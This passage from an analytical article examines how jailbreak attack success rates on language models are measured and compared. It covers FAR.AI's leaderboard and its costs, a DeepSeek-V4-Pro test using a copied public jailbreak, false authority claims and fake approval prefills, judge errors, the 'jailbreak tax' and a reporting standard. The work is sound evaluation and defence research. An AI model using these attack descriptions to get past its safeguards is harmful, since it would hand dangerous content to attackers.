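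The announcement also describes the $58 attack as drawing out harmful information in all five areas tested. The attack can't have worked reliably in all five, because none of the combinations was universal for biology on any of the four models. In Davies's example, too, biology was much better defended than other subjects.

These prices exclude labour. FAR.AI's researchers collected and adapted the techniques and wrote the software that combines them, and the prices apply only to an attacker who already has all of this. For someone starting from nothing, the API bill would be a small part of the cost.

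### What "held" means

None of the 1,000 random or 500 expert-guided combinations reached the 75% mark in any area on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for either model by this method, if one exists, would probably cost more than about $14,200. The same minimum applies wherever the test found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5. Because it depends on how much testing FAR.AI did, it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is stronger.

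If a share p of all technique combinations work, the chance that 1,000 random ones all fail is (1 − p)^1000. This drops to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so if all 1,000 fail, any larger share is unlikely. That is good evidence that working combinations are rare, but much weaker evidence that there are none, because the techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000.

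The 75% mark also leaves out attacks that work only sometimes. In the red-team study of Claude Fable 5 described earlier, tree search succeeded about 5% of the time. That rate would not count on the leaderboard, but it could be enough for an attacker who needs only one answer.

Errors by the judge make the mark harder to reach. People on FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 replies, and the automated judge missed 23.6% of the replies they considered successful attacks. If it missed that share of every attack's successes, a jailbreak that always worked would score about 76%. For biology the judge missed 33%, so the same jailbreak would score about 67% and fall short of the mark. The miss rate must vary between attacks, because the same project found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Even so, some of the apparent strength in biology may come from the judge's errors.

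Successful attacks that went undetected probably don't explain the results for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Human labellers checked a random sample of 100 replies from each of two older versions, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful attacks.

The leaderboard's most important limit is that it excludes adaptive attacks, which change in response to the target's replies. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. One of the excluded methods is Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which the UK AI Security Institute introduced in February 2026 as an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The leaderboard gives no evidence of whether Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would withstand it.

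### When the easiest attack already works

Breaking a model can take almost no skill. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, describe FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May. The model refused every direct request about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The testers then tried three attacks through DeepSeek's own API:

| Attack | Attacker's time | Access needed | ASR |
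|---|---|---|---|
| Old public jailbreak, copied unchanged | 15 minutes | User's prompt | 100% |
| Claim of special authority | 45 minutes | User's prompt and system message | 99.6% |
| Fake safety approval at the start of the reply | 150 minutes | Both of these and the start of the reply | 99.6% |

The public jailbreak, written for an earlier model (DeepSeek-V3.2) and shared on social media, worked on the new model without changes. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its normal ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

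Struppek and colleagues attribute the results to "low-skill attackers", but FAR.AI's own researchers chose the attacks. The label fits the copied jailbreak well, since anyone with API access can paste it, but a beginner might take far longer than 45 or 150 minutes to come up with the other two attacks.

If a test suite put these attacks in its easy, moderate and difficult tiers, the ASR would be nearly the same in all three, because the simple attack had already removed all the model's protection. Once the easy tier is at 100%, stronger attacks can't raise the ASR any further. A reader who missed this ceiling effect might conclude that the model copes with sophisticated attacks as well as it does with simple ones.

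Because the curve is S-shaped, the same increase in an attacker's gap changes ASR less near the ceiling. With the median slope of 1.73, an increase of 0.5 raises an ASR of 50% to 70%, but raises an ASR of 98% to just over 99%. With a few hundred requests per tier, a tester would easily detect the first change and probably miss the second.

A floor effect creates the same problem. On FAR.AI's leaderboard, expert guidance produced many more universal jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The skill of one experienced red teamer, with 500 combinations of fixed techniques, wasn't enough against those two models, but that doesn't show that skill is useless against them.

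In MLCommons' benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave fewer unsafe replies to disguised prompts than to plain ones. FAR.AI's results differ, perhaps mainly because MLCommons averaged eleven attacks, while FAR.AI reported three that worked. The two tests also used different requests and judges.

### How complex real jailbreaks are

All of these attackers were researchers or their software. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) instead studied what people type to chatbots. They collected 2.2 million conversations from general chatbot users, a site where people shared their wildest chats, and red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON. They analysed a sample of about 104,000.

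Their 12 measures of complexity include the length of a message, the variety of its vocabulary, how hard it is to read, how far a computer can compress it, and how well a small language model can predict its words. To compare two groups of messages, they used Cliff's delta:

δ = P(X > Y) − P(X < Y).

X is the score of a random message from the first group, and Y is the score of a random message from the second. A δ of 0 means neither group tends to score higher, and a δ of 1 means every message in the first group outscores every message in the second.

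The researchers compared successful jailbreaks, unsuccessful ones and normal conversations in pairs on all 12 measures, making 36 comparisons. The average δ was 0.016, and only three comparisons, all between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations, passed their threshold of 0.15 for a small effect. The largest was for length, at 0.20, which means a random message from a successful jailbreak is longer than a normal one about 60% of the time. The other two were for vocabulary and compression, and both may follow from length, because a longer message tends to repeat more words.

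Creo and colleagues conclude that users are "stuck" at a level of complexity close to that of ordinary chat, and that fears of an endless arms race are exaggerated. The data can't support so strong a conclusion, mainly because of how the study identifies jailbreaks. It counts a conversation as a successful jailbreak if software rates both the user's and the chatbot's messages as toxic, as an unsuccessful one if only the user's messages are toxic, and as normal otherwise. This method counts a rude reply to a user who swears as a jailbreak, and may miss a conversation in which a polite user obtains instructions for a nerve agent.

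This definition makes the study less likely to find complexity. Most disguises are meant to make a request look harmless, so a request encoded in Base64 or built up through innocent questions would probably get a low toxicity score. The most elaborate attacks would then count as normal conversation.

Creo and colleagues also checked whether each measure followed a power law, which would have meant a long tail of extremely complex messages. None did, and they took this as a sign of natural limits on complexity. But many other distributions, including the log-normal, also have no upper limit.

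Even with a perfect definition, the complexity of a text wouldn't measure the skill needed to find it, because it describes only the finished attack and not the search that led to it. A short, plain jailbreak may be the result of weeks of trial and error. Elaborate prompts can also take little skill to produce, like those that FAR.AI's software assembled at random.

Davies expects attacks to grow more complex over time, at least where dedicated attackers face strong defences. This doesn't contradict the finding about ordinary users, who are mostly a different group. But ordinary users can copy what experts find, a possibility Creo and colleagues raise themselves. One person worked out the jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2, and the DeepSeek test showed that anyone who saw the post could use it on the next model in about 15 minutes.

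## How to read a difference between tiers

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for concluding from a higher ASR that one tier's attacks are better than another's. The rates must estimate comparable quantities, and the test must measure those quantities accurately. They liken a common mistake to a medical study that compares two-year survival for a new treatment with three-year survival for the old one. Both figures may be correct, but the new treatment would look better even if it did nothing.

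The main comparisons of simple and complex attacks meet the first condition to very different degrees:

| Comparison | What made attacks more complex | Same requests | Same budget | Same judge | ASR as complexity rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox's scan with Microsoft's tool | More effort | Probably | No, the easy tier had more attacks | Yes | Rose, on seven successes |
| MLCommons, version 1.0 | A disguise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rose for small models, about level on average for large ones |
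| Bugnot and colleagues | A second layer | Partly | Yes | Yes | Rose for 5–14% of pairs |
| Cisco's closed models | A conversation | Not matched | No | Unclear | Rose for at least ten of 15 models, fell for three |
| Gasmi and colleagues | More steps in a chain | Unclear | No | Yes, but the criterion is unclear | Rose |
| Hughes and colleagues | More attempts | Yes | No, by design | Yes | Rose |
| FAR.AI's leaderboard | Expert choice of techniques | Yes | No, experts had half as many tries | Yes | Rose for two models, stayed at zero for two |

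MLCommons comes closest to changing only the complexity of the attack, and its results differed by model. Hughes and colleagues increased complexity by adding attempts, so the ASR could only rise or stay level. Most of the other increases in ASR coincided with a change in the requests, the budget or possibly how success was defined. A well-matched comparison can still show a large increase, as Dong and colleagues found with chains of malicious skills.

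### The same attack at different ranks

Microsoft ranks attacks by the effort they require from the attacker, while MLCommons' benchmark measures their success. This is why stock jailbreak templates can be in Microsoft's easy tier even though role-play and templates were the most successful family of attacks in MLCommons' benchmark.

Two measurements of success can rank the same attack very differently. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tested 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B, and PAIR was one of the two most effective. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three small open models. PAIR ranked sixth according to one of their judges, with an attack success rate of 20.7%. DeepInception, a science-fiction template that the attacker sends once, reached 37.3%, even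 though PAIR could draw up to nine replies to each request.

The attacker model may explain part of the difference, since Nguyen and colleagues used the old Vicuna 13B to write PAIR's prompts. Success rates also depend on the target. According to the same judge, persuasion prompts succeeded on every request to Vicuna 7B but only 22% of requests to Llama 2 7B. A suite that assigned tiers by measured success would therefore have to reassign them for each target.

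### One set of attacks and three judges

Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to each model and judged the replies in three ways. Keyword matching counts a reply as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. A fine-tuned classifier gives each reply a risk score. The third judge, Qwen3 30B, follows the StrongREJECT instructions of Souly and colleagues to assess whether the reply refuses and how specific and convincing it is.

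The table averages the results over the three models. The tiers come from applying Microsoft's definition of effort to the eight attacks, not from the study.

| Attack | Tier by effort | Keywords | Classifier | StrongREJECT criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | Easy | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception | Easy | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Harmful examples in the prompt | Easy | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
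| Persuasion | Moderate | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| GCG | Difficult | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | Difficult | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| PAIR | Difficult | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Repeated rewriting | Difficult | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| **Easy average** | | 58.7% | 21.3% | 18.4% |
| **Moderate** | | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| **Difficult average** | | 77.2% | 22.3% | 26.7% |

The attack success rate rises with each tier when responses are scored by keyword matching. The moderate tier has by far the lowest rate when the classifier scores them, and by far the highest under the StrongREJECT criteria. A tester could therefore report any of these three patterns for the same attacks on the same models.

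The low-resource-language attack shows how this happens. It translates the request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, which have relatively little text for a model to learn from. Of the 50 final replies from Vicuna, 31 only translated the request back into English. Such a reply contains no refusal phrase, so keyword matching counts it as a successful attack.

The other disagreements are harder to settle because nobody labelled the replies independently. The judges may use different definitions of success or make different mistakes. Qwen3 30B also wrote the persuasion prompts and guided PAIR's search, which may have affected its verdicts on both attacks. Nguyen and colleagues ran the full experiment only once and don't claim the differences are statistically significant.

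A judge can create a gap between tiers even if it is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two targets, which works the same way for two tiers. In each tier, half the attacks truly succeed and the judge classifies 80% of the replies correctly. In the first tier it catches 76% of the real successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures, for an ASR of 46%. In the second it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, for an ASR of 60%. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge, so a single accuracy figure can't rule this problem out. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest the problem is likely with attacks that append nonsense characters, which may produce confused replies that judges mistake for harmful ones.

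### Rearranging the attempts

Nguyen and colleagues also reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing how they used their attempts. On Vicuna, DeepInception had an ASR of 32% with one reply per request, while repeated rewriting had 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each. When DeepInception got five replies and rewriting got one search of up to five rounds, DeepInception's ASR rose to 66% and rewriting's fell to 16%. Both the number of replies and the number of starting points changed, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

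The baseline success rate for plain requests also depends on the number of tries and the judge. None of the 50 plain requests worked on Llama 2 7B with one try each, whichever judge scored the reply. With 100 tries each, the share that worked at least once was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the StrongREJECT criteria. In an informal manual check, it was about 42%.

### Replies with nothing useful in them

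A model can comply with a request and still give the attacker nothing. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic broke GPT-4 43% of the time, and found that the replies were generally vacuous or incoherent. Their StrongREJECT score therefore rewards useful detail as well as willingness:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A vague, unconvincing reply scores the same as a refusal.

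To check the StrongREJECT score, five people used the same scale to rate 1,361 replies to plain and disguised requests. Keyword matching overrated the replies by 0.48 on average and StrongREJECT by 0.01. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, keyword matching also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the opposite order to the human raters (a rank correlation of −0.39, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT). A judge that counts every non-refusal as a success can therefore exaggerate the ASR and favor the attacks that most reduce the quality of the replies.

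Specific and convincing advice may still be wrong. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured correctness by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and biology, and then jailbreaking them. They define the tax as the share of accuracy that the attack costs:

tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy.

The calculation leaves out refusals, so it measures the quality of the answers an attacker gets. Under PAIR, Llama 3.1 70B lost up to 91% of its accuracy on school-level maths problems, while filling the prompt with examples of compliance reduced accuracy only slightly. An attack's success rate was a poor predictor of how much accuracy would fall. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and TAP got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by as much as 26% in the same test.

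Heavier attacks seem to reduce a model's accuracy more. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models with harmless biology questions. The more text a jailbreak added, the more accuracy the models lost (rank correlation 0.69). This held both for ciphers and for other attacks, so long ciphers alone don't explain it.

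Stronger models lost much less accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement between the smallest and largest Llama 3.1 models. One possible reason for the difference is that 19 of the 28 jailbreaks used by Zhu and colleagues were ciphers, which a stronger model can decode better. In the earlier study, PAIR and TAP used a second model to rewrite the prompt, and a stronger target can't recover information lost in the rewriting.

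These losses can change the meaning of a tier table. For example, an easy tier might have an ASR of 20% with no loss of quality, and a difficult tier an ASR of 30%. If the difficult attacks reduce the target's accuracy by 33.1%, their rate of useful successes is about 0.30 × 0.669 = 20%, and the difference between the tiers disappears. If they reduce it by 7.7%, the rate is about 28%.

This is only a rough adjustment, because accuracy on multiple-choice questions isn't the same as practical help with a weapon. The loss may be larger on longer tasks. In a preliminary test by Zhu and colleagues, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals lost 40% on average when it had to work as an agent. All their results come from tests one developer ran on its own models.

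### A ten-point difference worked through

Consider the same two rates in more detail. A suite tries one easy and one difficult attack on each of 100 seed prompts, and reports an ASR of 20% for the easy tier and 30% for the difficult tier. If the tiers were independent samples, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 12 points.

The difference is 10 points, give or take 12, so the true difference could be zero. The suite would need roughly 290 seeds in each tier to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points.

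Both tiers used the same seeds, however, so the tester can compare them request by request. Let b be the number of requests that only the difficult attack broke, c the number that only the easy attack broke, and n the number of seeds. The difference is (b − c) / n, and its margin of error is

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

| Broken by both | Only by difficult | Only by easy | Difference in points | Broken by either |
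|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 ± 6 | 30 |
| 15 | 15 | 5 | 10 ± 9 | 35 |
| 6 | 24 | 14 | 10 ± 12 | 44 |
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 10 ± 14 | 50 |

Every row has the same pair of ASRs, but in the first two rows the paired results are good evidence of a real difference. Pairing narrows the margin of error when both attacks tend to break the same requests, and slightly widens it when they break different ones. A tester can calculate this only with a record of each request's result, which Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping.

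Even the paired margin depends on the assumption that the seeds are independent. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a popular public set, asked for bomb-making instructions. A model that refuses one of these will probably refuse most of them, so they provide less information than 24 unrelated requests would. Failures can also cluster by subject. In Fox's scan, five of the seven successful attacks were in the self-harm category, according to the breakdown on Microsoft's developer blog.

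Suppose the difficult attacks had five tries at each request and the easy attacks had one. To close the gap, the easy attacks would have to break ten of the 80 requests that withstood them. With four extra tries at each, they would need only a 3.3% chance of success per try, because 80 × (1 − 0.967⁴) ≈ 10. That is far below the 20% they achieved on the first try, though the remaining requests are presumably harder.

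Listing each strategy could change the conclusion again. Suppose the easy tier used four strategies on 25 seeds each and the difficult tier used two on 50 each:

| Tier | Strategy | Successes | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Base64 | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Easy | Reversed characters | 1 of 25 | 4% |
| Easy | Morse code | 1 of 25 | 4% |
| Easy | Stock template | 18 of 25 | 72% |
| Difficult | Crescendo | 10 of 50 | 20% |
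| Difficult | PAIR | 20 of 50 | 40% |

The tier rates are still 20% and 30%, but the stock template is the strongest attack. It leads PAIR by 32 points, plus or minus 22. A developer who read only the tier rates might work on defences against iterative attacks without addressing the template.

### Rising, flat, falling and high from the baseline on

A rise in attack success from tier to tier is consistent with better attacks defeating the guardrails. It can also come from a larger budget, from a judge that more readily counts complex attacks as successful, or from seeds that the suite's designers chose because models usually refuse them when they are worded plainly. The most useful check is to give the easy attacks the difficult tier's budget and have people label some replies from each tier.

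When attack success rates are similar across tiers, their meaning depends on how high they are. If every rate is near zero, the guardrails may be strong, or the attacks may be too well known or may not have run properly. If every rate is near 100%, the easy attacks have already removed the protection, so the difficult ones have almost no room to raise the rate. In between, attacks from different tiers can have equal success rates but succeed on very different requests.

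A falling rate has the same possible causes as the negative gaps in MLCommons' results: refusal, a garbled request or a reply that the judge couldn't read. Sending harmless questions through the same attacks helps to separate refusals from garbled requests. Zhu and colleagues checked some of their transcripts and found that success at decoding a cipher correlated with correct answers at 0.79.

A rate that is already high at the baseline may come from harmless seeds, like the question about adult websites. The same set of 160 requests includes ten about political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy for only one of them, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. If the seeds are harmful, a high baseline is the most serious of these patterns, because the requests succeed without any attack.

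### A short reporting standard

Readers could rule out most of these alternative explanations if every table of tiers came with six things:

- **The same seeds in every tier**, including the plain baseline, with the result for each request. The report should also explain how the testers chose the seeds and why an answer to each would be harmful.
- **The same judge in every tier**, with its definition of success, its version, and its rates of missed successes and false alarms for each tier. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting these errors by target and by attack method.
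- **A stated budget**, meaning the number of attempts, turns and searches per request, the rule for stopping, and any use of other models. The plain requests should get as many tries as the attacks.
- **Results for each strategy**, with the number of attempts behind each rate.
- **Intervals** for the rates and for the differences between tiers, using paired results where the seeds are the same. Repeating the whole run would also help, since Xu and colleagues warn that an attack with a high ASR may not work consistently.
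- **The share of requests broken by any attack up to each tier.** In the second row of the paired example, this is 20% after the easy tier and 35% after the difficult one.

The last figure is the closest to what an attacker with several methods could achieve, and it can be far above the ASR of any single method. On the three models that Souly and colleagues tested, the best single jailbreak had an average StrongREJECT score of about 0.74. Choosing the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each request raised the average to at least 0.95.

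Because this share can never fall as a suite adds attacks, it needs the stated budget and the judge's error rates beside it.

### Why simple tiers may still be worth keeping

Meeting this standard takes time, and a rough suite run every week may prevent more harm than a careful study run once. Automated suites are cheap. Souly and colleagues could run and judge a dozen jailbreaks on 313 requests in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar. The Cloud Security Alliance lists logging and integration with automated software testing among PyRIT's strengths. These features make it practical to repeat a scan whenever a developer changes the application.

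Simple tiers work best for repeated scans, in which a team compares an application with its own earlier version. Many of the tiers' faults matter less here because the seeds, attacks, budget and judge stay the same. The judge's mistakes partly cancel out if both versions reply in a similar style, and it matters little whether the "easy" attacks are really easy.

For example, suppose a team rewrites its system prompt and the easy-tier ASR goes from 2% to 9% on the same 100 seeds. Eight requests that the application used to refuse now succeed, and one that used to succeed now fails. If the rewrite had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. The team therefore has enough reason to review the eight replies before releasing the new version, and it doesn't need to settle what "easy" means to do so.

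The comparison is valid only while the suite stays fixed. An update to the tool can change the attacks or the judge, so the team should record the versions and rescan the old application after each update. A fixed suite also becomes less informative as developers train models against its attacks, and a model may then keep a steady score despite weaknesses to newer ones. Adding a few new attacks to each scan would help find those weaknesses, and reporting their results separately would keep the comparison valid.

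A team can also use tiers to decide what to focus on, even if the tiers don't measure anything precisely. Chouldechova and colleagues don't apply their criticism to red-teaming that serves as an "existence proof", where the aim is to find examples of failure. A confirmed harmful reply is worth fixing whichever tier it came from.
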